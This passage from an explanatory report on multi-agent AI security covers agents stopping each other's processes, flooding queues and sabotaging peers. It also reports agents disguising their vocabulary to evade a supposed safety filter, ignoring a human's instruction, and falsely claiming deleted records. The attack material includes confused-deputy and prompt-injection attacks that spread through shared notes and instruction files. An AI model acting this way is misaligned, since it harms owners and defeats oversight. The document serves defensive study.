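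Some agents disguised the names of new processes or launched decoys so that the real ones would survive. Others wrote background scripts to stop duplicate processes. Some wrongly assumed that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for certain words and stopping their processes, so they switched to a disguised vocabulary. This is arguably the most worrying reaction, because a careless set-up had led agents to try to evade what they believed was a safety control.

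Such fights could be common among agents that share a machine even though the overall rate is low. Suppose a company monitors a million responses, 200 of which come from agents competing in one folder, and in 50 of those 200 the agent stops another agent's process. That is 0.005% of all responses, but 25% of the responses in which a fight was possible. The system card gives only the rate across all responses. The mathematics case, in which many of the agents stopped others, suggests that the rate can be much higher when a fight is possible.

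Whether stopping another agent's process counts as misalignment in the Risk Report's sense depends on what the agent understood. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the report's definition, which covers computations that can influence the model's output and that a fully informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. On thezvi's reading, this excludes honest mistakes, such as stopping a colleague's process because the agent takes it for a leftover copy of its own. The exclusion does not cover an agent that knows the process belongs to a colleague and stops it to get more of the quota.

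### Why a common quota can reward stopping others

Agents can gain from stopping each other even when their tasks are compatible. Suppose ten agents share one account with a limit of 60 requests a minute. Each has a mathematics problem that takes 240 requests, and each could make 12 requests a minute if nothing held it back. Together they would make 120 a minute, twice the limit, so each gets only 6 and all ten finish after 40 minutes.

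Now suppose that after 10 minutes one agent stops five of the others.

1. By then each agent has made 60 of its 240 requests, so the five survivors have 180 left each.
2. The survivors can now make 12 requests a minute and finish after another 15 minutes, at minute 25 instead of minute 40.
3. The owner then restarts the five stopped agents from the beginning. They need 20 minutes and finish at minute 45.

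The remaining agents finish 15 minutes sooner, but the owner waits five minutes longer for the whole set because the stopped agents' 300 requests were wasted. If nobody restarts the stopped agents, the owner loses five solutions.

An agent can also take more of the quota without stopping anyone. Suppose the provider accepts requests at random until it reaches the limit, and one agent starts trying twice as often. It makes 24 of the 132 attempts each minute, so it gets about 10.9 requests accepted while the others get about 5.5 each. If all ten agents do the same, each gets 6 again, and the provider has to handle 240 attempts a minute instead of 120.

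Anthropic saw this happen on a much larger scale when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents quickly set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

The agents' similar behavior probably made things worse. In another of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents that act this alike will probably all flood a full queue at once.

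### Mistake, scarcity or overeagerness?

These cases suggest three explanations. The agents may mistake a peer for a fault or an attacker, compete for something scarce, or pursue their task almost regardless of the consequences. In a useful comparison from Anthropic's work, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game together. They had separate virtual machines and shared a code repository and a message forum.

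| Situation | Could every agent succeed? | Contact between the agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase with conflicting instructions | No | None at first | Sabotaged each other, then often agreed a truce |
| Mathematics problems in one directory | Yes, but more slowly | Apparently none at first | Many stopped other agents |
| Job queue with limited capacity | Probably, if they took turns | None | Flooded the queue |
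| Joint fantasy game | Yes | A forum | Abandoned clashing changes, or kept to their own files |

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which did so badly in the language experiment, behaved differently when they built the game. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and left most of them open, often because the changes conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent worked on its own files. Anthropic reports no sabotage in any of these groups, so conflicts between agents' work do not always lead to sabotage. But the game differed from the language experiment in both the common goal and the forum, so we can't tell which of them prevented it.

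Mistaken identity clearly played a part, but it can't explain everything. The agents in the language experiment assumed hostility where there was none, and fights often ended once they understood each other's instructions. In the accidental case, some agents blamed a safety filter. One Mythos Preview agent, however, considered taking away two other accounts' rights while noting that this could harm "real colleagues". It weighed that harm against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. Researchers could measure how much the mistake matters by telling half of the agents about each other from the start, but Anthropic reports no such comparison.

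Competition for a quota is harder to assess. In the mathematics case, the agents shared rate limits and a directory, so an agent might have stopped another to get more requests, to protect its files, or to remove an apparent duplicate. Testing agents with separate directories and a shared quota, and with a shared directory and separate quotas, would help distinguish these motives. In the language experiment, agents fought although Anthropic describes no shortage of requests, so a tight quota doesn't seem necessary for conflict. However, there was only one backend to control, which could reasonably be considered a scarce resource too.

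Overeagerness probably contributed too. According to the system card, Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. In some of these cases, measurements of its internal activity indicate that it is aware of overstepping. Anthropic also describes a sub-agent that wanted to edit a running job. The sub-agent and its supervising agent had both acknowledged that the human had told it not to, but the sub-agent treated an instruction from the supervisor as approval. Yet Mythos 5 also reached more truces than any other model in the language experiment, so a model's tendency to overstep when working for a user doesn't reliably predict how its conflicts with other agents will end.

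Anthropic suspects the difference lies partly in whether a model considers what the other agents want and how they will react. It says the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, happened because they repeatedly failed to do this. That fits the transcripts, but the experiment didn't measure this ability separately. Anderson expects overeagerness to become a bigger problem as companies train models harder to complete tasks, so that even small mistakes in instructions could cause conflict between agents that are supposed to cooperate. The mathematics case looks like an early example, although the mistake there was in how the agents were set up.

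Most plausibly, all three explanations apply. The agent keeps trying to finish its task, misreads what is blocking it, and has permission to remove the obstacle. A scarce quota gives it another reason to remove it.

### Proposed remedies

Anthropic suggests giving agents that compete over resources a central forum where they can agree on rules, such as how often each may send a request. It cautions that this depends on the agents' instructions and motivations, and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. To handle conflict more generally, it wants models to stop and defer to a human when instructions are ambiguous. It also calls for training environments that reward getting along with others, and for computer systems that give agents some equivalent of reputation and a way to appeal. Anthropic regards these as open problems and didn't test any of the proposals in the language experiment.

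Anderson argues that using a second model to watch for sabotage and grade agents during training won't solve the problem. As long as hostile behaviour earns a high reward, training will also favour agents that hide it better or collude to deceive the grader.

Hyrax recommends checking the agents' instructions for contradictions and running tests where the agents can't reach them. The company sells such tests, so it has a financial interest in the second recommendation. Comparing the instructions would have revealed the conflict over languages before the agents started. It wouldn't have helped in the mathematics case, where the tasks were compatible and the problem came from the shared directory and limits.

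Separate directories and separate quotas would have removed much of the cause there. In the example with ten agents, the owner could give each a fixed share of 6 requests a minute. An agent would then gain nothing by stopping another, because the stopped agent's share wouldn't pass to the others. But an agent working alone would still take 40 minutes instead of 20. The owner could let agents use idle shares, but then each would again gain from stopping the others.

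## How can agents together do what each is forbidden to do alone?

An owner who gives each agent its own folder and quota will probably also limit what each one may read and whom it may contact. Agents can obey all of these limits and still do together what neither may do alone. If one agent may read private data and another may send messages, the first can copy the data to a folder they share and the second can send it out, without either breaking a rule.

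### Two restricted agents and one folder

Suppose the online shop gets two new agents, each in its own sandbox. The accounts agent may read private sources (the customer list, the order history and the supplier contracts) but has no network access. The outreach agent may send email and post on the shop's public website, but it can't open any private source.

Private data can leave the shop only if some agent reads it and some agent sends it out. The accounts agent can read private data but can't send it out, and the outreach agent can send data out but can't read anything private. As long as the two have no contact, private data can't leave the shop.

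The developer then opens a common folder to both sandboxes so that the accounts agent can put the monthly sales figures there for the newsletter. The accounts agent can write anything it has read into this folder, and the outreach agent can send anything it finds there. The customer list, the order history and the contracts can now each leave by email or through the website, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 paths where there were none. A fourth private source would raise the number to 8, and a third outward channel would then raise it to 12.

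Customer data can leak without an attack on the shop. The accounts agent might add a table of the best customers to the shared file to explain a rise in sales, and the outreach agent might paste the whole file into the newsletter. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss this risk, because the accounts agent has no network access and the outreach agent has no direct access to private sources.

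Agents can also combine facts that are harmless separately. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent contributes the number 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A single agent can do something similar with several tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that combines a calendar, locations, emails and contacts to infer relationships that none of them discloses. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), controls that check one step at a time address this kind of leak less than any other kind.

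Narrower permissions would leave fewer such combinations, but they take work to maintain. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) points out that platforms usually grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, while agents' assignments can change every hour. Agents therefore hold far more permissions than their current task needs. The paper describes per-task permissions as unachievable in real systems. That claim seems too strong for a developer with two agents and a short list of folders, but plausible for a company with hundreds of agents.

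### How to find what a group can reach

*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives a general test for whether information or authority can pass from one user to another. In its example, Baker has no permission to read Charlie's file, but both can use a common mailbox. If Charlie copies the file into the mailbox, Baker can read the copy. Bishop and Snyder call this a de facto transfer, because Baker gets the information without permission to read the file. In a de jure transfer, Baker would get the permission itself. A copy is slightly less useful than the permission, since it may be incomplete and doesn't show later changes. But it can also reach people Charlie didn't intend, because anyone who later gains access to the mailbox can read it.

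Bishop and Snyder draw the system as a graph. Its points are either active, like users and agents, or passive, like files, and its arrows show who may read or write what. Information can pass directly from one point to another if the receiver is active and may read the sender, or if the sender is active and may write to the receiver. Two passive points can't pass information directly, because a file doesn't copy itself into another file. In their model, information can get from a source to a destination exactly when a chain of such steps connects them.

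The developer can use this to find everywhere the customer list might end up:

1. Mark the customer list.
2. Mark every agent that may read something marked.
3. Mark everything those agents may write to, including other agents they can send messages to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear.

With the common folder, the marks spread from the customer list to the accounts agent, the folder, the outreach agent, and finally email and the website. Without the folder, they stop at the accounts agent. They also stop there if the outreach agent may only write to the folder and the accounts agent may only read it. The outreach agent could then leave questions for the accounts agent, but no private data could come back. The time the test takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

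A marked channel shows only that the data could leave. The result can also be wrong if the map omits a channel. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents communicated through filenames in a package manager. A map that treated the package manager only as a source of downloads would have shown no connection between the agents.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) requires a review as soon as two agents hold permissions that would combine, even if no planned workflow connects them. The paper proves that adding agents to a group never removes such a combination, so a group that has passed review must be reviewed again when it grows. Groups with no connection between them can be reviewed separately.

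By this test, each of the three coding agents on the laptop can reach anything the others can, because they all run under one account and can write to nearly every folder the others read.

### Why checks on single actions miss the combination

Many harnesses check each action just before the agent carries it out, and some use a second language model as the judge. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, 2026) presents a constructed case in which two runs each look permissible but together violate a policy. Nine models that judged one action at a time almost always approved, blocking the case about as rarely as a harmless one. The same models objected when they saw both runs together, so they had evidently missed the violation because they saw only half of it at a time.

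A monitor could compare every action with every other, but a thousand actions form 499,500 pairs, and some violations require three or more actions. Pandey concludes that a monitor has to compare runs or accept false alarms.

Agents that carry out the actions have the same problem as the judges. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested eight models on 200 simulated office tasks with 17 agents in seven departments. In 160 of the tasks, the obvious way to do the job would break a rule. The models broke the rules in 14% to 98% of cases, mostly when data crossed from one department to another and the agent that used it didn't have the first department's policy. The researchers had deliberately removed the policy information from what the agents could read, so these rates show how often agents break a rule when they receive the data without it, not how often they disobey a rule they can see.

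An ordinary permission check wouldn't have helped much either. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) explains that a user may be allowed to call a tool even when policy forbids the particular transfer of information.

### The confused deputy

In the shop example, information moves from one agent to another. Requests can move too, so that an agent uses its own permission for someone who lacks it. This is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

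Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep statistics there, but that directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

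It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. It couldn't refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name those, or every file in its own directory, because someone with proper access might want output there. A list of forbidden names would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having permissions from two sources, the customer and the company, with no way to state which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

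Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name. The customer has no token for the billing file, so the attack can't start.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a definition for AI agents. Let R be the set of permitted accesses. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy if

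(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the salary database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own permission.

This definition is simple but covers too much. Hardy's customers presumably couldn't write to the statistics file either, so the compiler would count as confused every time it updated the statistics, which was its job. Rajani, Garg and Rezk give a more precise definition in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected item, the attacker either can't influence what the program writes there or could have written the same content directly. Programmers can exempt an influence they want. For example, in their version of Hardy's story, the compiler also calculates the bill, which should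 depend on what the customer compiles. But the definition covers only writing, so it doesn't apply to the salary example.

Capabilities provably don't stop every confused-deputy attack. They prevent an attacker from choosing a forbidden target, but the attacker may still control what the deputy writes to a permitted one. For example, if a finance agent legitimately holds a token for the payment system, an attacker can exploit it by influencing the amount or recipient of a payment, without having to name the system.

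Surapani and colleagues list three ways in which agents differ from Hardy's compiler. An agent's decision depends on its prompt and on chance, so a request that fails once may succeed when repeated. The permissions are spread over people, companies, sub-agents and services, whereas the compiler's came from two sources. And the attacker's request can arrive inside a document or an email that the agent was only supposed to read. The last difference seems the most serious, because a compiler receives the name of the output file in a fixed place, while a language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of the email as one stream of text.

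### A request that loses its limits

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the agent version with a user who wants a summary of the invoices in an inbox:

1. The user allows an orchestrator to read the inbox and summarise the invoices.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains text from an outsider.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent, but doesn't pass on the restriction to reading.
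5. The sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool makes the payment.

The payment service checks the credential correctly, but it can't detect that the request came from an email or that the user had allowed only reading. The decisive mistake is in step 4, where the restriction disappears because it existed only in the orchestrator's instructions.

This could happen without an outsider. An orchestrator normally shortens a task before handing it on, so "list the unpaid invoices" might reach the finance sub-agent as "deal with the unpaid invoices". Surapani and colleagues argue that each request should carry permissions that become narrower at each step, for instance through tokens that allow only part of what the sender may do. Whatever the mechanism, the payment tool has to check the limit, because stating it in the sub-agent's prompt would only move the same weakness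 to the sub-agent.

### Agents that start or reconfigure other agents

A restricted agent may also be able to start a less restricted one. Suppose the developer's harness denies the login agent network access but lets it start a research sub-agent that may browse the web. The login agent can send the sub-agent a message and read its answer. In the marking test, that connects the login agent to everything the sub-agent can reach. The login agent's network restriction then has little effect unless the sub-agent declines the request.

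The safe rule is that a new agent gets only the permissions that its role and its parent's restrictions both allow. The research sub-agent would then have network access when an unrestricted orchestrator starts it, but not when the login agent does. This can make the sub-agent useless, so a developer may prefer to let it browse and restrict what the login agent may send it. If only the harness enforces the restriction, an agent started from the command line may not inherit it, because a new copy of the program may load its own default rules.

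If one agent can change another's settings, even a correct map of the permissions may soon be out of date. Harnesses commonly keep permission rules in files, often in the project folder. An agent that can write to such a file can influence what another agent may do the next time that agent starts. This can lead to what Bishop and Snyder call a de jure transfer, in which an agent acquires a permission and not just a copy of some data. An agent may also make such a change innocently, for example by editing the settings to make its tests pass when they fail for lack of access. Every agent that loads the file then has the wider permission.

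The developer can prevent this by storing the rules where no agent can edit them. Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any change to its code. They recommend requiring a new approval whenever the agent's tools change.

### A test of attacks and a defence

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports confused-deputy attacks on the multi-agent systems AutoGen, AIOS-AutoGen and AIOS-MetaGPT. In the main example, a trusted agent controls a household's door lock, and the user installs a search agent from an unverified source. The search agent can't open the door itself, but its hidden instructions make it ask the other agents to do so, and the lock agent complies. The attack also works if the search agent is benign but reads a web page with injected instructions.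 The paper shows that these attacks are possible but gives no success rates for them.

Their defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which the system applies rules that programs can't change. On an ordinary computer, by contrast, any program running under a file owner's account can change who may open the file. SEAgent labels each agent by whether its source is trusted, and each tool by what it acts on and how sensitive it is. As the agents work, it records the path information takes, and before each tool call it checks that path against its rules.

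One of SEAgent's rules forbids any path from an untrusted agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above "low", no matter how many trusted agents are in between. In the household example, the path runs from the search agent to the lock agent to the door, so SEAgent blocks the call.

The larger tests used single agents. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are collections of prompt-injection attacks, and API-Bank consists of ordinary tasks that require one or more tools. Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from each other.

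| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database (physical harm, InjecAgent) | 80.00% | 4.71% or 54.55%, depending on where the text enters | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
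| Harmless two-tool tasks blocked | – | 18.31% | 0% |
| Harmless tasks with three or more tools blocked | – | 5.88% | 5.13% |

The API-Bank figures in the table come from a version of the test that Ji and colleagues rewrote to fit all three systems. In the original version, correctness fell from 72.97% without SEAgent to 68.29% with SEAgent and its memory component switched on. The whole loss came from two-tool tasks, where correctness dropped from 74.39% to 50%. It rose on one-tool tasks and on tasks with three or more tools. The overall loss is modest, as Ji and colleagues say, but the loss on two-tool tasks is large. The average time for a one-tool task also rose from 1.83 to 5.79 seconds, mainly because of the memory component.

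There is much less evidence for groups of agents. Ji and colleagues found no large collection of confused-deputy attacks to test against, so they show only that SEAgent blocks the household attack. They also ran 60 travel and mortgage tasks with groups of nine and five agents, and groups using SEAgent completed slightly more of the users' goals than unprotected groups. But they switched off the rules for this test because the tools were simulated, so the result doesn't show how much useful work the rules would block in a group.

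The 0% figures also depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. SEAgent produced two false alarms in the rewritten test, both after an agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered". Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so injected instructions could then get through.

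SEAgent would probably need an extension to protect the shop's common folder. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the record connects agents with the messages they exchange and the tools they call, but it doesn't connect one agent's write to a file with another agent's later read. The newsletter leak happens through such a write and read. The developer could label everything from the folder as private, but then the outreach agent couldn't email the sales figures either.

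### Rules that follow the data

A more general solution, called information-flow control, is to attach the restriction to the data. The customer list gets the label "private", and so does everything an agent produces after reading it. When the accounts agent writes a summary into the common folder, the summary carries the label. When the outreach agent reads the summary, its later emails carry the label too, and the mail tool won't send them outside the shop. This avoids the 499,500 comparisons because each label records the relevant part of the data's history.

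Siu and colleagues require that if a single action sends information from sources s₁, s₂ and so on to a destination d, every pair (s₁, d), (s₂, d) and so on must be in the set of permitted flows. For the shop's two agents, the developer would decide about each of the six paths separately, and could, for example, let order details leave by email while keeping the other five paths closed. A per-agent restriction can't express this, because it applies equally to everything the outreach agent sends.

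A permission may need to specify a destination more precisely than "email". An order confirmation, for example, should go only to the customer who placed the order. *Deny Without Disabling* proposes permissions that specify the object, the operation, the destination and the acting agent. These permissions can also apply to a combined object, such as a complete access code, even though neither half is secret by itself.

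Labels are hard to carry through a language model. When an ordinary program copies a number, it can copy the number's label too. Rajani and colleagues show that this isn't enough to stop every attack, because data can also influence which of two steps a program takes. Tracking these indirect influences as well prevents every confused-deputy attack in their model, but it takes more computation. In a language model, any text in the input may affect any word of the output. Siu and colleagues describe an ideal function that identifies which inputs an agent acted on, but acknowledge that a perfect version may not exist in practice. It is safest to assume that every output carries the labels of everything the model has read.

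### Do these rules block too much useful work?

Under that assumption, labels accumulate. If the outreach agent opens one private file, every email it writes for the rest of the session counts as private, even a reply about opening hours. Ji and colleagues encountered this problem with a user who searches the web and later asks for a photo. A lasting record would wrongly treat the two requests as connected. SEAgent therefore clears both the record and the agent's context after each request. When a later request needs earlier information, the memory component retrieves that information along with its origin.

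Siu and colleagues make the objection more general. A filter that blocks every outside instruction to delete a file will also block a legitimate clean-up, and an agent forbidden to follow instructions from websites can't cook from an online recipe. They propose judging an action by its context, including who asked for it and whether it serves the user's task. That would block less of the useful work, but it again relies on a judgement that a language model may get wrong.

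There is little evidence on how often good rules would block legitimate work. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, participants expected the proposed system to stop less than 2% of legitimate operations, but they did not measure this. Even 2% could be a nuisance, because a company whose agents carry out 5,000 legitimate operations a day would have 100 of them blocked.

The system could ask a person in such cases, as SEAgent can. But Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmations lead people to approve mechanically or to grant broad permanent approvals. SEAgent also offers a permanent exception, but only for the exact path the user approved.

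The objection is strongest against broad rules, such as a ban on all email after an agent has read anything private. It is weaker if the owner can name the flows that the work requires. For the newsletter, an ordinary program could pass only twelve monthly totals from the accounts agent to the folder. Injected text couldn't make this program do anything else, and the outreach agent would have all it needs. The developer would still have to choose the figures carefully, because if only one customer bought anything in a month, that month's total would show what that customer spent.

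## How does one compromised agent endanger the others?

A shared folder can leak private data, and it can also spread malicious instructions between agents. An agent may read a web page that contains a prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. If it copies that text into a file, message or note, other agents that read the copy may follow it too. How far the injection spreads depends mainly on how many agents read each copy and how often they comply. Researchers have made harmful ideas spread among agents in tests, but some models resisted. In one controlled experiment, a short warning stopped nearly all of the spread.

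### From one web page to three agents

Suppose the online shop's login agent searches the web for an error message and opens a forum page where an attacker has planted an instruction. The agent follows it and adds a line to the notes that all three agents load at the start of a session. The database and release agents read that line the next morning, even though they never visit the forum.

On the laptop, this gives the attacker only a limited advantage, because the login agent already runs under the developer's account and could do most of the damage alone. However, the release agent publishes new versions all the time, so a harmful release from it is less likely to stand out. The attacker gains more in larger groups of agents. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders can reach only the few agents that deal with the outside world, while agents deeper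 in the group may have more permissions. An attacker whose injection reaches one of these deeper agents can use it as a confused deputy or get its credentials.

The text can travel by several routes, which differ in when other agents read it and where it stays.

| Route | When another agent reads the text | Where the text stays |
|---|---|---|
| Message | When the recipient next checks its messages | The recipient's session and the message log |
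| Common project file | When a task leads an agent to the file | The file |
| Stored memory | At the start of a session, or when a search finds the note | The memory file |
| Project instructions | At every start | The instruction file |
| Installed skill (written guidance for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts) | When a task calls for the skill | The skill's folder |

Project instructions are probably the most dangerous of these routes because the harness presents the instruction file as the owner's own rules. An agent has some reason to distrust a forum page, but nothing shows it that text injected into the instruction file came from a stranger.

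*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that combines two of these places. The attack writes itself into the section an agent reads at the start of every session, and it adds a general rule to the project instructions so that the agent's ordinary replies spread it to other agents. Depending on the version, the replies contain a link, a recommendation for a harmful skill or a piece of code. The infected agent can keep doing its normal work, which makes the attack harder to notice.

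### When an injection dies out and when it spreads

Suppose *n* other agents read the text that a compromised agent passes on, and each of them follows it and passes it on again with probability *p*. On average, one compromised agent then compromises

R = n × p

others. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for diseases. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which gives an epidemic account of failures in groups of agents, cites the theory that Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927.

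If two agents read each copy of the injection and each has a 30% chance of complying, R is 0.6, so the first agent compromises 0.6 others on average, those compromise 0.36 more, and so on. The injection stops spreading after compromising an expected total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first.

Suppose an agent that reads a copy of the injection has a probability p of 30% of being compromised. If five agents read each copy, then R, the average number of agents each copy compromises, is 1.5. The average number of newly compromised agents per round then grows from 1 to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4, and after ten rounds it would be 58 if the group were large enough. The injection can keep spreading only if each copy has more than 1/p readers. At 30%, it dies out with three readers per copy but can keep spreading with four.

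An injection can also die out by luck when R is above 1. With five readers, the first agent has a 17% chance of compromising no other agents, and the spread has a 32% chance of stopping by itself at some point.

For three agents on one laptop, the risk depends largely on how often they read the injected text. An agent usually reads a message once, but it may load a notes file at the start of every session. If an agent complies with a malicious note in that file 5% of the time, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This assumes that the sessions are independent. A model that recognises the injection will probably reject it all 20 times, so the true figure may be much lower.

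### Why restarting one agent is not enough

Suppose the developer notices on Tuesday that the login agent is behaving oddly, closes it and starts a new one. The new agent's context, the text that the model works from, doesn't include the forum page. But the harness loads the notes file, so the instruction is back before the agent starts its task.

Cleaning the file while the other agents keep running doesn't work either. The database agent read the note on Monday and still has it in its session. When it next updates the notes, it may write the instruction back. The developer therefore has to clear both places:

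1. Stop every agent that has read the file, along with any scheduled jobs and background programs that these agents started.
2. Restore the notes, project instructions and skills to versions from before the visit to the forum.
3. Start all the agents in new sessions.

The second step is the hardest, because the developer has to know when the injection arrived. If the notes are in Git, their history will show when the injected line first appeared, but restoring an older version also deletes the useful notes the agents have added since. If a restored file links to a web document the attacker can edit, the attacker can put the instruction back.

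### Live agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports both weaknesses in live agents. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, stored memory and messaging services. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

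Each agent had its own virtual machine, so the agents shared chat channels and email but no files. An agent could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. The setup did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against giving strangers direct access to an agent's chat channels.

In the case closest to the online shop's, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When the researcher told Ash to follow the day's rules, it refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the rules, and Ash eventually complied with all of them. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed people from the server. Ash also sent Jarvis the link and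 explained the document, unprompted. That gave the researcher a way to reach a second agent, though Jarvis could read the rules without obeying them.

Another case involving Ash shows that the problem extended beyond the memory file. A researcher who objected to appearing in one of Ash's public posts got Ash to delete people's names from its memory files. Ash then claimed that the record was gone, but its running session still contained the whole conversation.

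Agents also passed on false information. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and asked it to warn everyone about a supposedly dangerous person. Ash emailed its whole contact list. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account was temporarily suspended.

In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. They did so for about an hour, then stopped on their own. In that time they designed a method for coordinating agents and wrote it up as a skill. In an earlier attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare the two. It corrected the mistake after about six minutes.

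Other attacks failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to publish a fake system update with instructions for other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the hidden part of the message, recognised its purpose and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

Agents sometimes helped each other resist, too. A researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed it on Discord, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to explore their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying. An injection that writes itself into memory would persist into later sessions, but the researchers found no lasting record of this exchange in Mira's memory files, so Mira may well have complied again in a later session.

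Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. Doug and Mira both rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They checked the claim by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts that the email said had been taken over. They were right about the email, but each treated the other's agreement as confirmation even though both had relied on the same flawed check.

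Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't try to measure how often they happen. The agents' unusually wide permissions also made failures easier to produce. We have to look to controlled experiments for rates of spread.

### From the first demonstrations to measured spread

The first demonstrations date from 2024. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari injected instructions that copied themselves from one agent to the next. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that a single compromised agent could infect others through the agents' ordinary messages, and that the spread followed patterns known from epidemics. Also in 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented Morris II, a self-copying prompt that spread between AI email assistants.

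In attacks through shared memory, the system often stores incoming text word for word and later shows it to other agents, even if no agent has accepted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a form of spread that is harder to achieve, in which an agent has to persuade others to adopt an idea and pass it on.

In one experiment, researchers put six coding agents in one sandbox with a shared task list. The agents could edit files, run commands, send each other private messages and write to their own memory files. The exception was one agent that could only send messages, and it started with instructions to hold a certain belief and spread it. To find instructions that spread the belief well, the researchers had another model rewrite them over several generations and tested how many agents adopted the belief with each version.

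Each agent ran for 30 turns, then learned that its context was about to be wiped and had one last chance to write to memory. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file then clearly promoted the belief. This strict measure misses agents that act on the belief without recording it.

Harmless beliefs, such as a strong concern for whales, spread among nearly all the models. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents that used DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run where this belief spread, agents abandoned their programming task and began probing the cloud system that hosted their sandbox.

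The spread also depended on how the agents were connected. When the first agent could message only one other, which then had to pass the belief on to the rest, few agents adopted it. This fits the formula, because the first agent's *n* fell from five to one and its R could no longer exceed 1. But the researchers had developed the messages in the fully connected group, so they may have been badly suited to a chain.

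In a second experiment, agents exchanged messages in brief meetings and had their context wiped between sessions. Ideas still spread because infected agents wrote them into memory and configuration files, which survived the wipes, along with a request to copy them onward.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, because the messages take effort to develop and often fail when the model or set-up changes. That seems fair, although some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes two of the three models that resisted the harmful belief. The researchers also deliberately infected the first agent, so the experiment measures how far a compromise spreads but not how easily an outsider could cause the first one.

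### A refusal that spread without an attacker

Behaviour can spread by the same routes even without an attack. Commentators on Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describe an experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looks harmless but makes a model misbehave. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account.

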